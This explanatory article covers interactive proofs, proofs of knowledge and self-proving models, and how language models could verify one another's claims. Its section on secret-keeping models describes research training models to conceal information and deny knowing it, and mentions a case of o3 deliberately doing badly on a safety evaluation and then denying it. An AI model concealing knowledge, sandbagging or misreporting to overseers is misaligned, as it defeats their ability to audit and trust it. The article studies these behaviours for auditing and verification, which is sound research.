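# How language models could prove to one another that they know something

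## Interactive proofs: how a weak checker can test a stronger party

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a checker with limited computing power tests a claim made by a stronger party it does not trust. Complexity theorists and cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s for computing machines in general, and it applies directly to language models that report results to one another. Suppose model A tells model B that two large networks are wired differently, so that no renaming of the first network's nodes would turn it into the second. B has tried and failed to settle the question itself, so it must decide whether to believe A.

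B can't tell from A's manner whether A knows the answer. A model that guessed can claim to be certain and add a page of plausible reasoning, just as a model that worked the answer out can. If A is about as likely to write such a page when its claim is false as when it is true, reading the page should leave B about as confident in the claim as before. B needs a task that A will do well if its claim is true and badly if it is false, however clever or eloquent A is.

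A can prove some claims by sending data that B can check quickly. *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026), the notes of an MIT lecture, gives several examples. If A claims that a large number is the product of two primes, A sends the primes and B multiplies them. If A claims that two networks are the same except for the names of their nodes, A sends the list of renamings and B compares the links one by one. Such data is called a witness, or certificate, and the problems that have short witnesses form the class NP. It is harder to prove that two networks differ. A network of n nodes has n! possible renamings (about 2.4 × 10^18 for 20 nodes), and A would have to show that all of them fail. Nobody knows a short certificate that does this for every pair of networks.

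Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, proposed letting the checker ask questions. They compared an ordinary proof to one "written down in a book", which has to answer every objection in advance, and their own kind to one "explained in class", where listeners can interrupt. They also let the checker toss coins and accept a very small chance of error. László Babai independently devised a similar scheme the same year. Babai and Moran (1988), in *Arthur-Merlin Games*, present it as a contest between King Arthur, who is intelligent but impatient, and Merlin. Arthur recognises Merlin's powers but does not take his word.

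### The two conditions

The prover makes the claim and the verifier tests it. The claim is about an object x, here the pair of networks, and L is the set of all x for which the claim is true, here all pairs that differ. V is the verifier, P is a prover that follows the protocol, and (P, V)(x) is V's verdict after their exchange about x. A protocol is an interactive proof for L if V's total work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x and two further conditions hold.

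Completeness: if x is in L, then Pr[(P, V)(x) = accept] ≥ 2/3.

Soundness: if x is not in L, then for every prover P′, Pr[(P′, V)(x) = accept] ≤ 1/3.

Pr is the probability over the coin flips made during the exchange. It does not measure how often claims of this sort are true, and V does not need to estimate that.

The two conditions are deliberately unequal. Completeness concerns one prover that follows the protocol and is able to do what it asks, while soundness covers every prover, including one with unlimited computing power that knows V's program and breaks the rules wherever that helps. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out in the journal version of their paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, that the verifier therefore doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works, and only has to trust its own coin flips. This means B does not have to estimate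 how capable or honest A is.

Because of this lopsidedness, acceptance is strong evidence for the claim, but rejection may mean either that the claim is false or that the prover was too weak or careless to defend a true one.

The thresholds 2/3 and 1/3 allow an error of one in three, which is too high for practical use, but repetition shrinks it quickly. V runs the whole protocol many times with fresh coins and takes the majority verdict. By a standard bound on sums of independent trials, about 250 runs bring both kinds of error below one in a million. In many protocols, an honest prover with a true claim never fails, so V can reject at the first wrong answer and needs far fewer runs.

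### Two graphs and a hidden coin

The two-network problem has a protocol of this better kind. Mathematicians call a network a graph, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one can turn it into the other. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gives a way to prove that two graphs are *not* isomorphic.

V tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, G0 or G1, and keeps the result secret. It shuffles the names of the chosen graph's nodes at random and sends the shuffled graph, H, to the prover. The prover must say whether H came from G0 or G1, and V compares the answer with its coin toss.

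For example, let G0 be a chain of four nodes, and let G1 be a star, with one node linked to each of the other three. Both have four nodes and three links. Shuffling changes the nodes' names but not how they are linked, so if some node of H has three links, H came from the star, and otherwise it came from the chain. The prover can therefore answer correctly every time. For graphs with hundreds of nodes, a feature that distinguishes them may be very hard to find, but only the prover has to find it, while V just tosses a coin, shuffles the names and compares the prover's answer with the toss.

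If A's claim is false, the two graphs are the same graph under different names. A random shuffle of G0 then produces the same graphs, with the same probabilities, as a random shuffle of G1, so H reveals nothing about the coin flip. The prover can only guess, and it is right half the time, whatever its computing power. The coin flips are independent, so it passes 20 rounds with probability 2^-20, or 1 in 1,048,576. In the version by Goldreich and colleagues, V sends all its shuffled graphs in one message, one for each link in the graph, so the exchange takes two messages in all.

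MIT's *Lecture 11*, a set of slides from the same course as the lecture notes, gives an everyday example. Alice wants to convince Bob, who is colour-blind, that a page has two colours on it. Bob takes the page, tosses a coin out of her sight, and either turns the page upside down or leaves it as it was. Alice then has to say whether he turned it. If the page has only one colour, she can only guess. If she is right a hundred times in a row, Bob can be sure that the page has a difference he cannot see.

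Mennicke (2026) begins a lecture at TU Dresden, *Interactive Proof Systems*, by asking whether a rational mathematician could accept a formal claim without the slightest idea of how to prove it. After 20 rounds, B accepts that the graphs differ but has learned nothing about why. This is the idea behind zero knowledge, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 1985 together with interactive proofs. B can't convince a third model by showing it the transcript, because the transcript contains only coin flips and matching answers, which B could have made up alone. The protocol establishes a fact about the graphs, but showing that the prover has a particular witness takes a stronger kind of protocol, called a proof of knowledge.

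### Where the verifier's strength comes from

B is weaker than A but can still catch it in a false claim, because B has private randomness and asks a question whose answer it already knows. B could not work out which graph an arbitrary H came from, but it knows the source of this H because it made H itself.

The protocol works only if the coin stays secret. A prover that sees the coin knows the right answer and passes whether or not the graphs differ. In any interactive proof, if the verifier tosses no coins at all, the prover can predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand, and that script is an ordinary certificate. Goldreich and colleagues therefore note that interactive proofs with such a verifier cover only problems in NP.

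A language model acting as the verifier should take its coin flips from a random number generator rather than make them up. If A could predict B's choices 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because the two are copies of the same model, a false claim would survive 20 rounds about once in 27,000 attempts instead of once in a million.

This protocol relies on secret coin tosses, but interactive proofs in general do not need them. In Babai's version, the prover, Merlin, sees each coin toss as soon as the verifier, Arthur, makes it. The two schemes seemed to differ in power until Goldwasser and Sipser showed in 1986 that any claim provable with secret coins is also provable with public ones, though the public-coin protocol is different and usually more complicated. The prover must still commit to each answer before it learns the next toss.

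### How much a weak checker can check

For a few years the graph problem seemed to be an isolated case. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, from a complexity theory course, results from 1987 suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones. Two new proofs followed within two weeks in December 1989. Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that a prover can convince a weak verifier of the exact number of solutions to a logical formula. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, extended their method to every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is the most that interactive proofs can cover.

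IP is the class of all problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (a fixed power of the length of the input), however long it takes. Because such a computation can reuse its memory, its running time may grow exponentially with the length of the input. Shamir's theorem states that the two classes are the same. So if a machine with moderate memory could work out the answer to a question, even if it took impossibly long, a fast verifier can check that answer by talking to a sufficiently powerful prover. For example, the verifier can check that a formula has no solution, that it has exactly 2^100 − 13 solutions, or that one player can force a win in a game of limited length. The theorem also implies that no problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof with a single prover.

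The counting protocol lets a verifier check a sum that it could not compute itself. For the formula "x or y", where each variable is 0 (false) or 1 (true), the verifier rewrites the formula as the polynomial x + y − xy, which equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding the polynomial's values over the four possible assignments gives the number of solutions, 3. An honest prover claims 3 and sends the sum over y alone, h(x) = x + 1. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 3.

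Suppose the prover claims 4 instead. It then has to send a false partial sum that matches the claim, say 2x + 1, since 1 + 3 = 4. The verifier picks a random number for x, perhaps 5, which has no meaning as a logical value but can be put into a polynomial. The prover's formula gives 11. The verifier puts x = 5 into the original polynomial, adds the results for y = 0 and y = 1, and gets 6, which exposes the false claim. The prover would have escaped detection only if the verifier had picked x = 0, the single point where 2x + 1 and x + 1 agree, and that is very unlikely because the verifier draws its number from an enormous range.

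With more variables, the verifier cannot compute the last sum directly, so it asks the prover to justify the value at the random point by the same procedure, one variable at a time. A prover that has lied once has to keep lying about smaller and smaller sums until it reaches one that the verifier can compute. Mennicke's analysis puts the chance that a lying prover escapes detection, for a formula of length 100, below 1 in 10^26. The verifier makes its random choices in public and does not know the right answers in advance. It relies on two different low-degree polynomials agreeing at very few points.

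### When the parties are language models

The theorem applies only to claims with an exact formal meaning, for which the set L is well defined. Much of what one model might tell another, such as that a plan is sound or a summary is fair, has no such meaning. The theorem also allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real model has. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a stricter kind of protocol, the doubly-efficient interactive proof, in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier even less, while soundness still holds against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power. These protocols are closer to what a real model could carry out, but they do not cover all of PSPACE unless many widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong.

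Using a language model as the prover lowers completeness but does not affect soundness, as long as an ordinary program does the verifying. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*. They gave language-model agents true claims to prove, including that two graphs were not isomorphic, and used verifiers that would accept a false claim with probability at most 2^-23. Since all the claims were true, any rejection was due to the prover's failure. Over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an average of 21 of the 40 multi-round tasks, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra completed about 9. In 8 of Sol's failures and 7 of Terra's, the model had found the right method but still did not get through the protocol. When the researchers told Terra how each instance was built and what strategy would solve it, it completed 22 tasks.

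Using a language model as the verifier is a more serious change, because both guarantees depend on V doing its small job without mistakes. A program can compare an answer with a coin flip flawlessly, but it cannot judge as reliably whether an argument in ordinary language has met an objection. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which uses frozen models (models not trained for the protocol) in both roles, notes that a model near the limit of its competence may reject a good argument, which breaks completeness, or overlook a flaw, which breaks soundness. The paper therefore claims neither property and instead examines whether the verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice.

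Repetition also helps less when the verifier is a language model. The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying one half by itself 20 times, which is valid only because each round uses a fresh coin toss, independent of the earlier ones. A model that misses a flaw in the first round may well miss it in the next 19, for the same reason. Zhang and Sedoc (2025) assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops both assumptions and bounds the verifier's two kinds of error separately.

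## What it takes to show that a model possesses knowledge

B can be certain that a statement is true and still not know whether A has the information behind it. Dividing the successive powers of 3 by 7 leaves the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 has an exponent that produces it. The same holds when a prime of several hundred digits replaces 7 and a suitable number replaces 3, but then nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent for a given remainder. If A says that it has found one, a proof that the exponent exists doesn't help B check this claim, because the exponent always exists.

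Soundness doesn't settle this, because it limits what a prover can achieve only when the statement is false, and "an exponent exists" is always true. B needs a proof of knowledge, and to define one we have to decide what it means for a machine to know something.

### The knowledge extractor

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced proofs of knowledge in 1985 but did not formally define them. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) found the definitions commonly used afterward inadequate for some applications. Its own definition starts from a relation between an object x and its witnesses. For example, x could be a remainder and its witness the exponent that produces it. The prover knows a witness if an efficient procedure, called the knowledge extractor, can obtain a valid one from the prover. The extractor may send the prover any messages, rewind the conversation to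 an earlier point and try a different message there.

Whether a prover knows the witness does not depend on how it stores the witness or whether it ever states it. Bellare and Goldreich treat each reply from the prover as one step, however long it takes to produce, so a prover that works out the witness on the spot counts as knowing it, just like one that had it stored.

A prover with no witness may still pass now and then by luck. Let p(x) be the probability that the verifier accepts a given prover on x. In one common form of the definition, a single extractor must work for every prover and satisfy

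Pr[the extractor outputs a witness for x] ≥ p(x) − κ(x).

The knowledge error, κ(x), is the acceptance rate that a prover might reach without knowing anything. If κ is 50 per cent and the verifier accepts a prover 90 per cent of the time, the extractor finds a witness in at least 40 per cent of its attempts, and it can try again if it fails. If the prover's acceptance rate is no higher than κ, we can't conclude anything about what it knows. Bellare and Goldreich's own version lets the extractor run until it succeeds, and allows it more time when the prover convinces the verifier less often.

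The older definitions required nothing of the extractor when a prover succeeded only rarely. Bellare and Goldreich show why this matters with an example in which Alice sends Bob the solution to a puzzle only if he first convinces her that he already has it. This should tell Bob nothing new, but under the older definitions nobody can prove that it doesn't, because Bob might sometimes convince her without having the solution and then receive it. The same problem arises for a model that will discuss a confidential file only with models that already hold it.

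### Extracting a renaming from the prover

The graph problem shows how an extractor works. This time A claims that two graphs are the same except for the names of their nodes, and that it knows the renaming that turns one into the other. A could prove this by sending the renaming, but suppose it keeps the renaming secret.

Ribeiro's *Interactive proof systems and zero-knowledge proofs* gives a protocol for proving knowledge of a renaming of nodes that turns one graph, G0, into another, G1. The prover shuffles the names of G0's nodes at random and sends the resulting graph, H. The verifier then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask how H comes from G0 or how it comes from G1. A prover that knows the renaming can answer either question, since it made H from G0 and can get from G1 to G0. If no such renaming exists, H can match at most one of the two graphs, so any prover fails at least half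 the time.

The coin toss is essential. If the verifier always asked about G1, a cheat could shuffle G1 instead of G0 and pass every time.

*Computational complexity* (2021), notes from a lecture at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research, describes an extractor that rewinds the prover. The extractor runs the prover until H arrives, saves the prover's state, asks how H comes from G0, and records the answer. It then restores the saved state and asks how the same H comes from G1.

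Let G0 be the chain 1–2–3–4 and G1 the chain 2–4–1–3, and suppose the prover's shuffle turns G0 into 3–1–4–2. The first answer gives the first two columns below, and the second gives the last two.

| Node of G0 | Its name in H | Node of G1 with that name in H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

Leaving out the middle column gives the secret renaming: 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 3. Anyone could find the renaming for a chain of four nodes without these answers, but two answers of the same kind would also reveal it for graphs with thousands of nodes. This works only if both answers concern the same H. In two separate runs the prover would make two different shuffles, so the answers could not be combined to find the renaming.

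The extractor's chance of success depends on p, the probability that the prover passes. Let q0 and q1 be the prover's chances of answering the two questions correctly from a given saved state. The extractor needs both answers, which it gets with probability q0 × q1. Since (1 − q0)(1 − q1) cannot be negative, q0 × q1 is at least q0 + q1 − 1. The verifier picks each question half the time, so the average of q0 + q1 over all states is 2p, and each attempt succeeds with probability at least 2p − 1. This lower bound is 1/2 for a prover that passes 75 per cent of the time and 1/50 for one that passes 51 per cent of the time.

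The guarantee disappears at p = 1/2 because a prover that knows nothing can guess which question is coming, shuffle the matching graph and be right half the time. The knowledge error of one round is therefore 1/2, and running 20 rounds in succession reduces it to 2^-20. In an honest run, the prover answers only one question about each H, so the verifier does not get the renaming but concludes that the prover could have answered the other question too.

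### Rewinding a language model

In the blog post *Do language models possess knowledge (soundness)?*, online by May 2023, Tarun Chitra and Henry Prior proposed applying these ideas to language models. They suggested testing what models can do by using several models instead of prompt tuning, and asked whether models can be viewed, "at least to one another", as possessing knowledge. That phrase makes the question easier to handle, because B only has to find out whether A can do what a party without the knowledge could not, rather than whether A has an inner state that deserves to be called knowledge.

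Chitra and Prior compare interactive proofs to Socratic questioning, citing the scene in Plato's *Meno* where an enslaved boy arrives at a geometric proof by answering Socrates's questions. On their account, the verifier is satisfied once the prover has answered enough questions correctly. This proves knowledge only if an extractor could obtain a witness from any prover able to answer the questions. The *Meno* scene is a doubtful model for such a proof because Socrates's questions lead the boy and may supply part of what he ends up knowing. In the graph protocol, a coin toss decides the question, which contains no hint of the renaming.

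Extraction suits language models in one respect. Bellare and Goldreich describe a prover as a function that takes the conversation so far and returns a probability for each possible next message, which nearly describes a language model. Whoever runs the model can resend the same conversation with a different last question as often as they like, and the model, unlike a human witness, will have no memory of the other versions.

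The rerun has to restore everything the model was using, including private reasoning, notes and the results of earlier searches. If A had worked out its shuffle in a scratchpad that the operator then deleted, A might be unable to answer either question about H. B usually can't order a rerun, because it only exchanges messages with A, but A's operator or developer can.

A bigger difficulty is that an ordinary fact has no witness that a program can test. If A claims to know that the platypus lays eggs, an extractor can obtain the sentence "the platypus lays eggs", but a program can check it only against a stored answer. The definition also becomes empty for a single fixed fact, because an extractor with the answer built in would succeed with every prover, including one that had no information about the platypus. What B should ask for depends on the kind of claim.

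| What A claims to have | What would count as showing it | What B still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A solution, such as the factors of a number | A witness that a program accepts, or a protocol with an extractor | How A came by it |
| A skill, such as telling two graphs apart | Success on fresh, randomly chosen tasks, at a rate that guessing could not reach | Whether A can do other kinds of task |
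| A public fact | Right answers to questions that B can check, including questions about what follows from the fact | Whether A remembered the fact or looked it up |
| A private document | Details that B picks at random from its own copy and that A could not infer from elsewhere | Whether A holds the document or is asking someone who does |
| A secret, such as a password or a hidden instruction | Opening the lock, or a match with a record made beforehand | Who else has it |

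The formal definition fully covers only the first row and passwords and other secrets that a program can test. A skill has no single witness, so B has to rely on statistics, as it did when testing whether A could tell two graphs apart. For a private document, B needs its own copy or at least a fingerprint of it. A good language model may also be able to reconstruct a surprising amount of a predictable document from its title, without having read it.

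### Models trained to keep a secret

Rewinding recovers a witness from a prover that is trying to convince the verifier. It is harder to show that a model has knowledge it denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while refusing to admit they knew it, then tested whether a smaller model could identify the information.

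The researchers built three families of models trained to keep a secret. Each model in the first family had a secret word ("gold", "moon" or "flag") and gave hints about it without saying it. Models in the second followed a coded instruction in their prompts, such as an order to reply in Polish, but would not reveal or decode it. Models in the third answered personal questions as if they knew whether the user was a man or a woman, but denied knowing when asked. The researchers first checked that the training had worked. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompts.

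The auditor was a smaller language model, to imitate a weak party checking a stronger one. It knew what sort of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word or the user's gender, and five at the coded instruction. GPT-4 scored each of those five for closeness in meaning, and the best one counted. In the harder test, the secret-keeper was responding to direct attempts to make it confess. It mostly either gave the secret away or refused, and a refusal gave the auditor no information.

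Some methods worked only through text, and others read the model's internal activity. The most effective ones had the model continue a text the auditor had begun, either the model's own reply or the user's next message. With these, the auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the coded instruction and on the user's gender. Reading the internal activity also improved on the baseline in those two settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without calling up the secret internally, in which case its internal activity would not reveal the secret.

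In this test, every method was largely ineffective on the secret word, though combinations of methods did notably better. The researchers attributed the text methods' failure to training that had strongly suppressed one particular English word.

The team also took internal readings from the original models, which had never learned the secrets. These readings did not help the auditor and sometimes misled it. The one exception was a slight signal on the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. Without this comparison, a right answer might only have shown that the auditor was good at guessing. The results also depended on how the models were trained. In an earlier draft, the researchers had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data for the word and gender models, and the internal readings looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

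This is extraction in a looser sense than Bellare and Goldreich's. No theorem guarantees that the auditor will succeed, and "female" is not a witness that a program can test. The researchers could check the guesses only because they had planted the secrets. An auditor that extracts the word "moon" from an unfamiliar model has no known answer to compare it with. The secrets also came from a single round of training on examples, and Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise more naturally may be harder to find.

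### Failed extraction and ignorance

If an extractor recovers a renaming that it could not have found by itself, the prover had it. A failed extraction doesn't show that the prover lacks the renaming, because the prover may be withholding it. The definition has the same asymmetry. A prover that knows the renaming but answers every question wrongly is never accepted, so p is 0 and the inequality places no requirement on the extractor.

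Further questioning can't remove the problem, because a model that knows something can always say whatever a model that doesn't know it would say. A good protocol only prevents a model from passing as one that knows something it doesn't. In practice, most attempts to get the secret-word models to reveal their words failed, even though the models had certainly learned the words, since they gave hints about them. Cywiński and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

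A failed search is still some evidence that A holds no secret, and a better search method makes it stronger evidence. Suppose B puts the chance that A holds a secret at 50 per cent, then uses a method that finds nine such secrets in ten and never finds one that isn't there. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9 per cent. With a method that finds one secret in ten, it falls only to about 47 per cent. However, B knows the method's success rate from tests on models with planted secrets, and A may be better at hiding things than those models were. Records of A's training data and prompts would be better evidence that A has never seen a document than A's own statements.

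### What "know" means for a language model

Philosophers generally expect more of knowledge than an extractor tests, since it does not check whether the prover believes anything or has reasons for it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) begin by asking whether GPT-4 truly knows that the Earth is round. They turn five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions that one could apply to a language model, and they find inconsistencies and gaps in how language technology researchers use the word.

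What B would have to test depends on how knowledge is defined. If knowledge is true belief, A should firmly believe the statement and what follows from it. A model that agrees that the platypus is a mammal and that it lays eggs, but denies that any mammal lays eggs, has a weak claim to know either fact. If knowledge also needs justification, B has to examine A's grounds as well, and a right answer with an invented explanation fails. Some philosophers tie knowledge to the good use of intellectual abilities, so B would also have to test how A reached its answer. On a more practical view, knowing something means being able to use it to predict correctly, which B could test with questions alone.

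The extractor is closest to the practical view. If A guesses the factors of a large number by luck, the extractor will still recover them, though most philosophers would say that A did not know them when it guessed. B has little reason to care about this difference, since it can check the factors by multiplying them. When the question is the capital of a country, a lucky guess gives B no reason to trust A's next answer, so the philosophers' extra conditions matter most where there is no witness to check.

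Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether language models can know things. The survey is evidence of how experts use the word "know". B can avoid the word by testing whether A can produce the witness, can do the task again on a fresh example, or will draw the right conclusions from the fact.

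### When a display is cheap to produce

For most claims, B will have no extractor and will have to judge A's knowledge from a performance. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) analyse how people do this in *Undermining Mental Proof*. A display of knowledge is convincing when someone without the knowledge would find it very hard or impossible to produce. In a technical interview, mentioning an obscure fact about the field used to be evidence that a candidate knew much else about it, because people rarely learned such a fact alone. A candidate who can get the fact from a language model may know nothing else about the subject.

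The argument concerns people who use AI, but it also applies to a model that can search the web or consult another model. Suppose B starts out 50 per cent confident that A has the knowledge and gives A ten hard questions. If a model with the knowledge would pass 95 per cent of the time and a model without it 1 per cent, a pass raises B's confidence to about 99 per cent. If a model without the knowledge can look up the answers and pass 90 per cent of the time, a pass raises B's confidence only to about 51 per cent.

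The test may still give some evidence if A can look things up. Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss costly signals, which are actions that are credible because they would be too hard to fake. They point out that if AI halves the effort for everyone, some difference remains between those who find the task easy and those who find it hard. The signal stops working when both groups can do the task equally easily. A time limit might therefore help B if A has to read through long documents, but not much if A can get an answer from a stronger model in two seconds. Questions about a private document still work if nobody A can consult has a copy.

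A formal proof of knowledge also does not detect borrowed answers. If A passes each question about the graphs to a third model, C, and returns C's answers, the extractor can rewind A and C together and recover the renaming, even though only C had it. This is because the definition counts A and everything it consults as a single prover. That does no harm if B only needs someone to have the renaming. But if B wants to know whether A can do the job alone, or whether A has seen a confidential file, the operator has to cut A off from its tools and other models before the questioning starts.

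## Claims that a program can check

B is in the strongest position to judge A's claim when an ordinary program can check it. A can then be any language model, however unreliable, because B relies only on the program and on having given it the right claim to check.

Suppose A claims that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 21 (the largest whole number that divides both) is 3. Along with the answer it sends two more numbers, −2 and 3. B divides 30 and 21 by 3, finds no remainder either time, and then works out

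30 × (−2) + 21 × 3 = −60 + 63 = 3.

Any number that divides both 30 and 21 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 3, and A's answer is right.

The division and the sum catch different mistakes. If A answers 6, it can find multipliers that give 6, since 30 × (−4) + 21 × 6 = 6, but 6 doesn't divide 21. If A answers 1, the division test passes because 1 divides both numbers, but every sum of multiples of 30 and 21 is a multiple of 3, so no multipliers give 1. Every false answer fails at least one of the tests, whatever A sends with it, so the soundness error is zero. B doesn't need any randomness to run the tests.

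A can find the multipliers with Euclid's algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainders. Dividing 30 by 21 leaves 9, and dividing 21 by 9 leaves 3, which divides 9 exactly. A then works backwards from 3 = 21 − 2 × 9. Replacing 9 with 30 − 21 gives 3 = 3 × 21 − 2 × 30. B could run the algorithm too, so it doesn't strictly need A here. But checking A's answer is simpler, because it takes two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, however many steps the algorithm needs.

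### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to send this certificate with its answers. The experiment illustrates the more general idea of a Self-Proving model, which answers a question and then proves to a fixed program that the answer is right. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) presented the same work at the NeurIPS conference as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

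The motivating example is a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks. The score measures how often the model is right over many questions, but he wants to know whether it is right about this one.

Let x be a question drawn from the distribution μ, y the model's answer and V the checking program. The theory combines a guarantee about V with a measurement of the model.

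Soundness of V: for every x, every false y and every prover, Pr[V accepts y] ≤ s.

Verifiability of the model: Pr[V accepts y], where μ supplies x and the model supplies both y and the proof.

Soundness holds for each question separately, while Verifiability is only an average, because nobody can expect a trained network to succeed on every input. A model with a Verifiability of 95 per cent on school algebra might almost never prove its answers about an unusual kind of equation. It still couldn't convince V of a false answer about such an equation, except with probability s.

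A model with Verifiability β answers correctly at least β − s of the time. B will usually care more about how many of the answers that V accepts are false. For questions drawn from μ, that share is at most s/β. If s is one in a million and β is 60 per cent, fewer than two in a million accepted answers are false. With the same s, if the model can prove only one answer in 10,000, up to 1 per cent of accepted answers could be false, so a model that can prove few answers needs a stricter verifier.

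Somebody has to write V for each kind of task and prove that its soundness error is small. Amit and colleagues note that this is possible in principle for every yes-or-no question in PSPACE, but otherwise don't try to settle which tasks allow it.

### Training the prover

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. Transcript Learning starts from recorded exchanges in which V accepted a correct answer. Each record contains the question, the answer, V's queries and the replies, and the model learns to reproduce the prover's part token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Under certain assumptions, the model's expected Verifiability reaches 1 − ε if the number of training samples, N, satisfies

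N ≥ 4 × (C × B₁ × B₂ / ε)².

C is the largest number of tokens the prover sends, B₁ limits how sharply the model's outputs change with its parameters, and B₂ limits the size of the parameters in a good solution. Doubling the length of the proofs quadruples the number of samples in the bound, which is a reason to design protocols with short messages. The theorem also assumes that the training objective is concave, so that small uphill steps lead to the best solution. This generally isn't true for neural networks, so the formula suggests which quantities matter but can't predict how much data a real model needs.

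Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback needs no recorded proofs. The model produces its own attempts against a simulated V, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This works only if V accepts some of the early attempts, so Amit and colleagues suggest beginning with Transcript Learning. They don't prove that Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback converges.

They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which other researchers have since used on large language models, as an implementation of their method. Paradise (2026), one of the four authors, is more guarded in *Self-Proving Models*, the slides of an MIT lecture, which list this adoption of the method with the words "sort of". This kind of training rewards whatever the checking program accepts, including anything it accepts by mistake.

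### Right answers without proofs

Amit and colleagues used pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000 and a network with six to seven million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They already knew that such a network could learn to give the greatest common divisor with over 99 per cent accuracy. To find out how often it could also supply the multipliers, they tested it on 1,000 pairs that it hadn't seen in training.

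After Transcript Learning, the network gave a correct answer with a valid proof for 60.3 per cent of the pairs, and a correct answer with a failed proof for another 38.5 per cent. V would therefore have rejected 39.7 per cent of the answers. About 97 per cent of those rejected answers were correct, so a rejection would give B almost no evidence that an answer was false.

The gap nearly closed when the researchers added intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training examples. The network then wrote out some working before the multipliers, V ignored the working, and the share of proved answers rose to 96.7 per cent. The network learned to do more than copy out the steps. A network that had only learned to copy, from examples showing at most five steps, could have proved its answers only for pairs on which the algorithm finishes within five. The networks exceeded this limit at every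 maximum number of steps the researchers tried.

These results show that a network can learn to prove its answers, but they provide little evidence about hard problems, since Euclid's algorithm is fast. The protocol also consists of a single message.

### Protocols with several rounds

When A sends B a single certificate, it can work everything out beforehand. In a multi-round protocol, A has to answer questions it could not foresee, and each reply has to be consistent with the earlier ones. Shu and colleagues built Merlin-Bench to test both kinds of proof with large language models that can write and run code. The benchmark contains 100 cases from 15 families of problems, arranged in three tiers.

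The first tier has 36 cases in which the model sends one certificate. In some, the model must find the greatest flow through a network of pipes. It sends the flow in each pipe, which shows that at least this much can get through. It also sends a division of the network into two parts, one containing the source and the other the outlet. If the pipes from the source's side to the outlet's side have a total capacity equal to the flow, no more can get through. One of these networks has 18,944 pipes, so the model has to write a program to produce the certificate.

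The second tier has 40 multi-round cases from six families. The table gives each verifier's highest probability of accepting a false claim.

| What the model must prove | Bound on the soundness error |
|---|---|
| Two graphs differ | 2^-24 |
| A polynomial has a given sum over all 0/1 inputs | below 2^-50 |
| A layered circuit gives a stated output | below 2^-49 |
| A circuit has at least a given number of different outputs | below 2^-23 |
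| A formula with "for all" and "there exists" is true | below 2^-49 |
| A graph has a route through every node exactly once | 2^-24 |

The bound for the polynomial comes from the protocol for counting solutions, which takes up to 400 rounds. In each round, a false polynomial of degree at most five can agree with the true one at no more than five points, and the verifier picks its point from p = 2^61 − 1 numbers. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim with probability at most 400 × 5/p. Five of the six verifiers never reject a prover that follows the protocol, and the circuit-output verifier rejects such a prover less than once in 10 billion runs.

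The third tier has 24 cases that use existing formal proof tools, eight each for Lean, Dafny and DRAT. Lean checks mathematical proofs, Dafny checks that programs do what a formal description requires, and DRAT files record proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

A model had 600 seconds for each case, including the time spent reading the task and waiting for the verifier to check the result. It had one attempt per case and could not retry after a rejection. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62.0 cases and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41.3. Sol passed 25.0 single-certificate cases to Terra's 19.7, and 16.0 cases with formal tools to Terra's 12.3. The multi-round cases accounted for more than half of the gap between their totals. Shu and colleagues also report one full set of scores for each of ten models, with DeepSeek V4 Pro running in two software environments.

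| Model and software | One certificate (36) | Multi-round (40) | Formal tools (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus, Claude Code | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet, Claude Code | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
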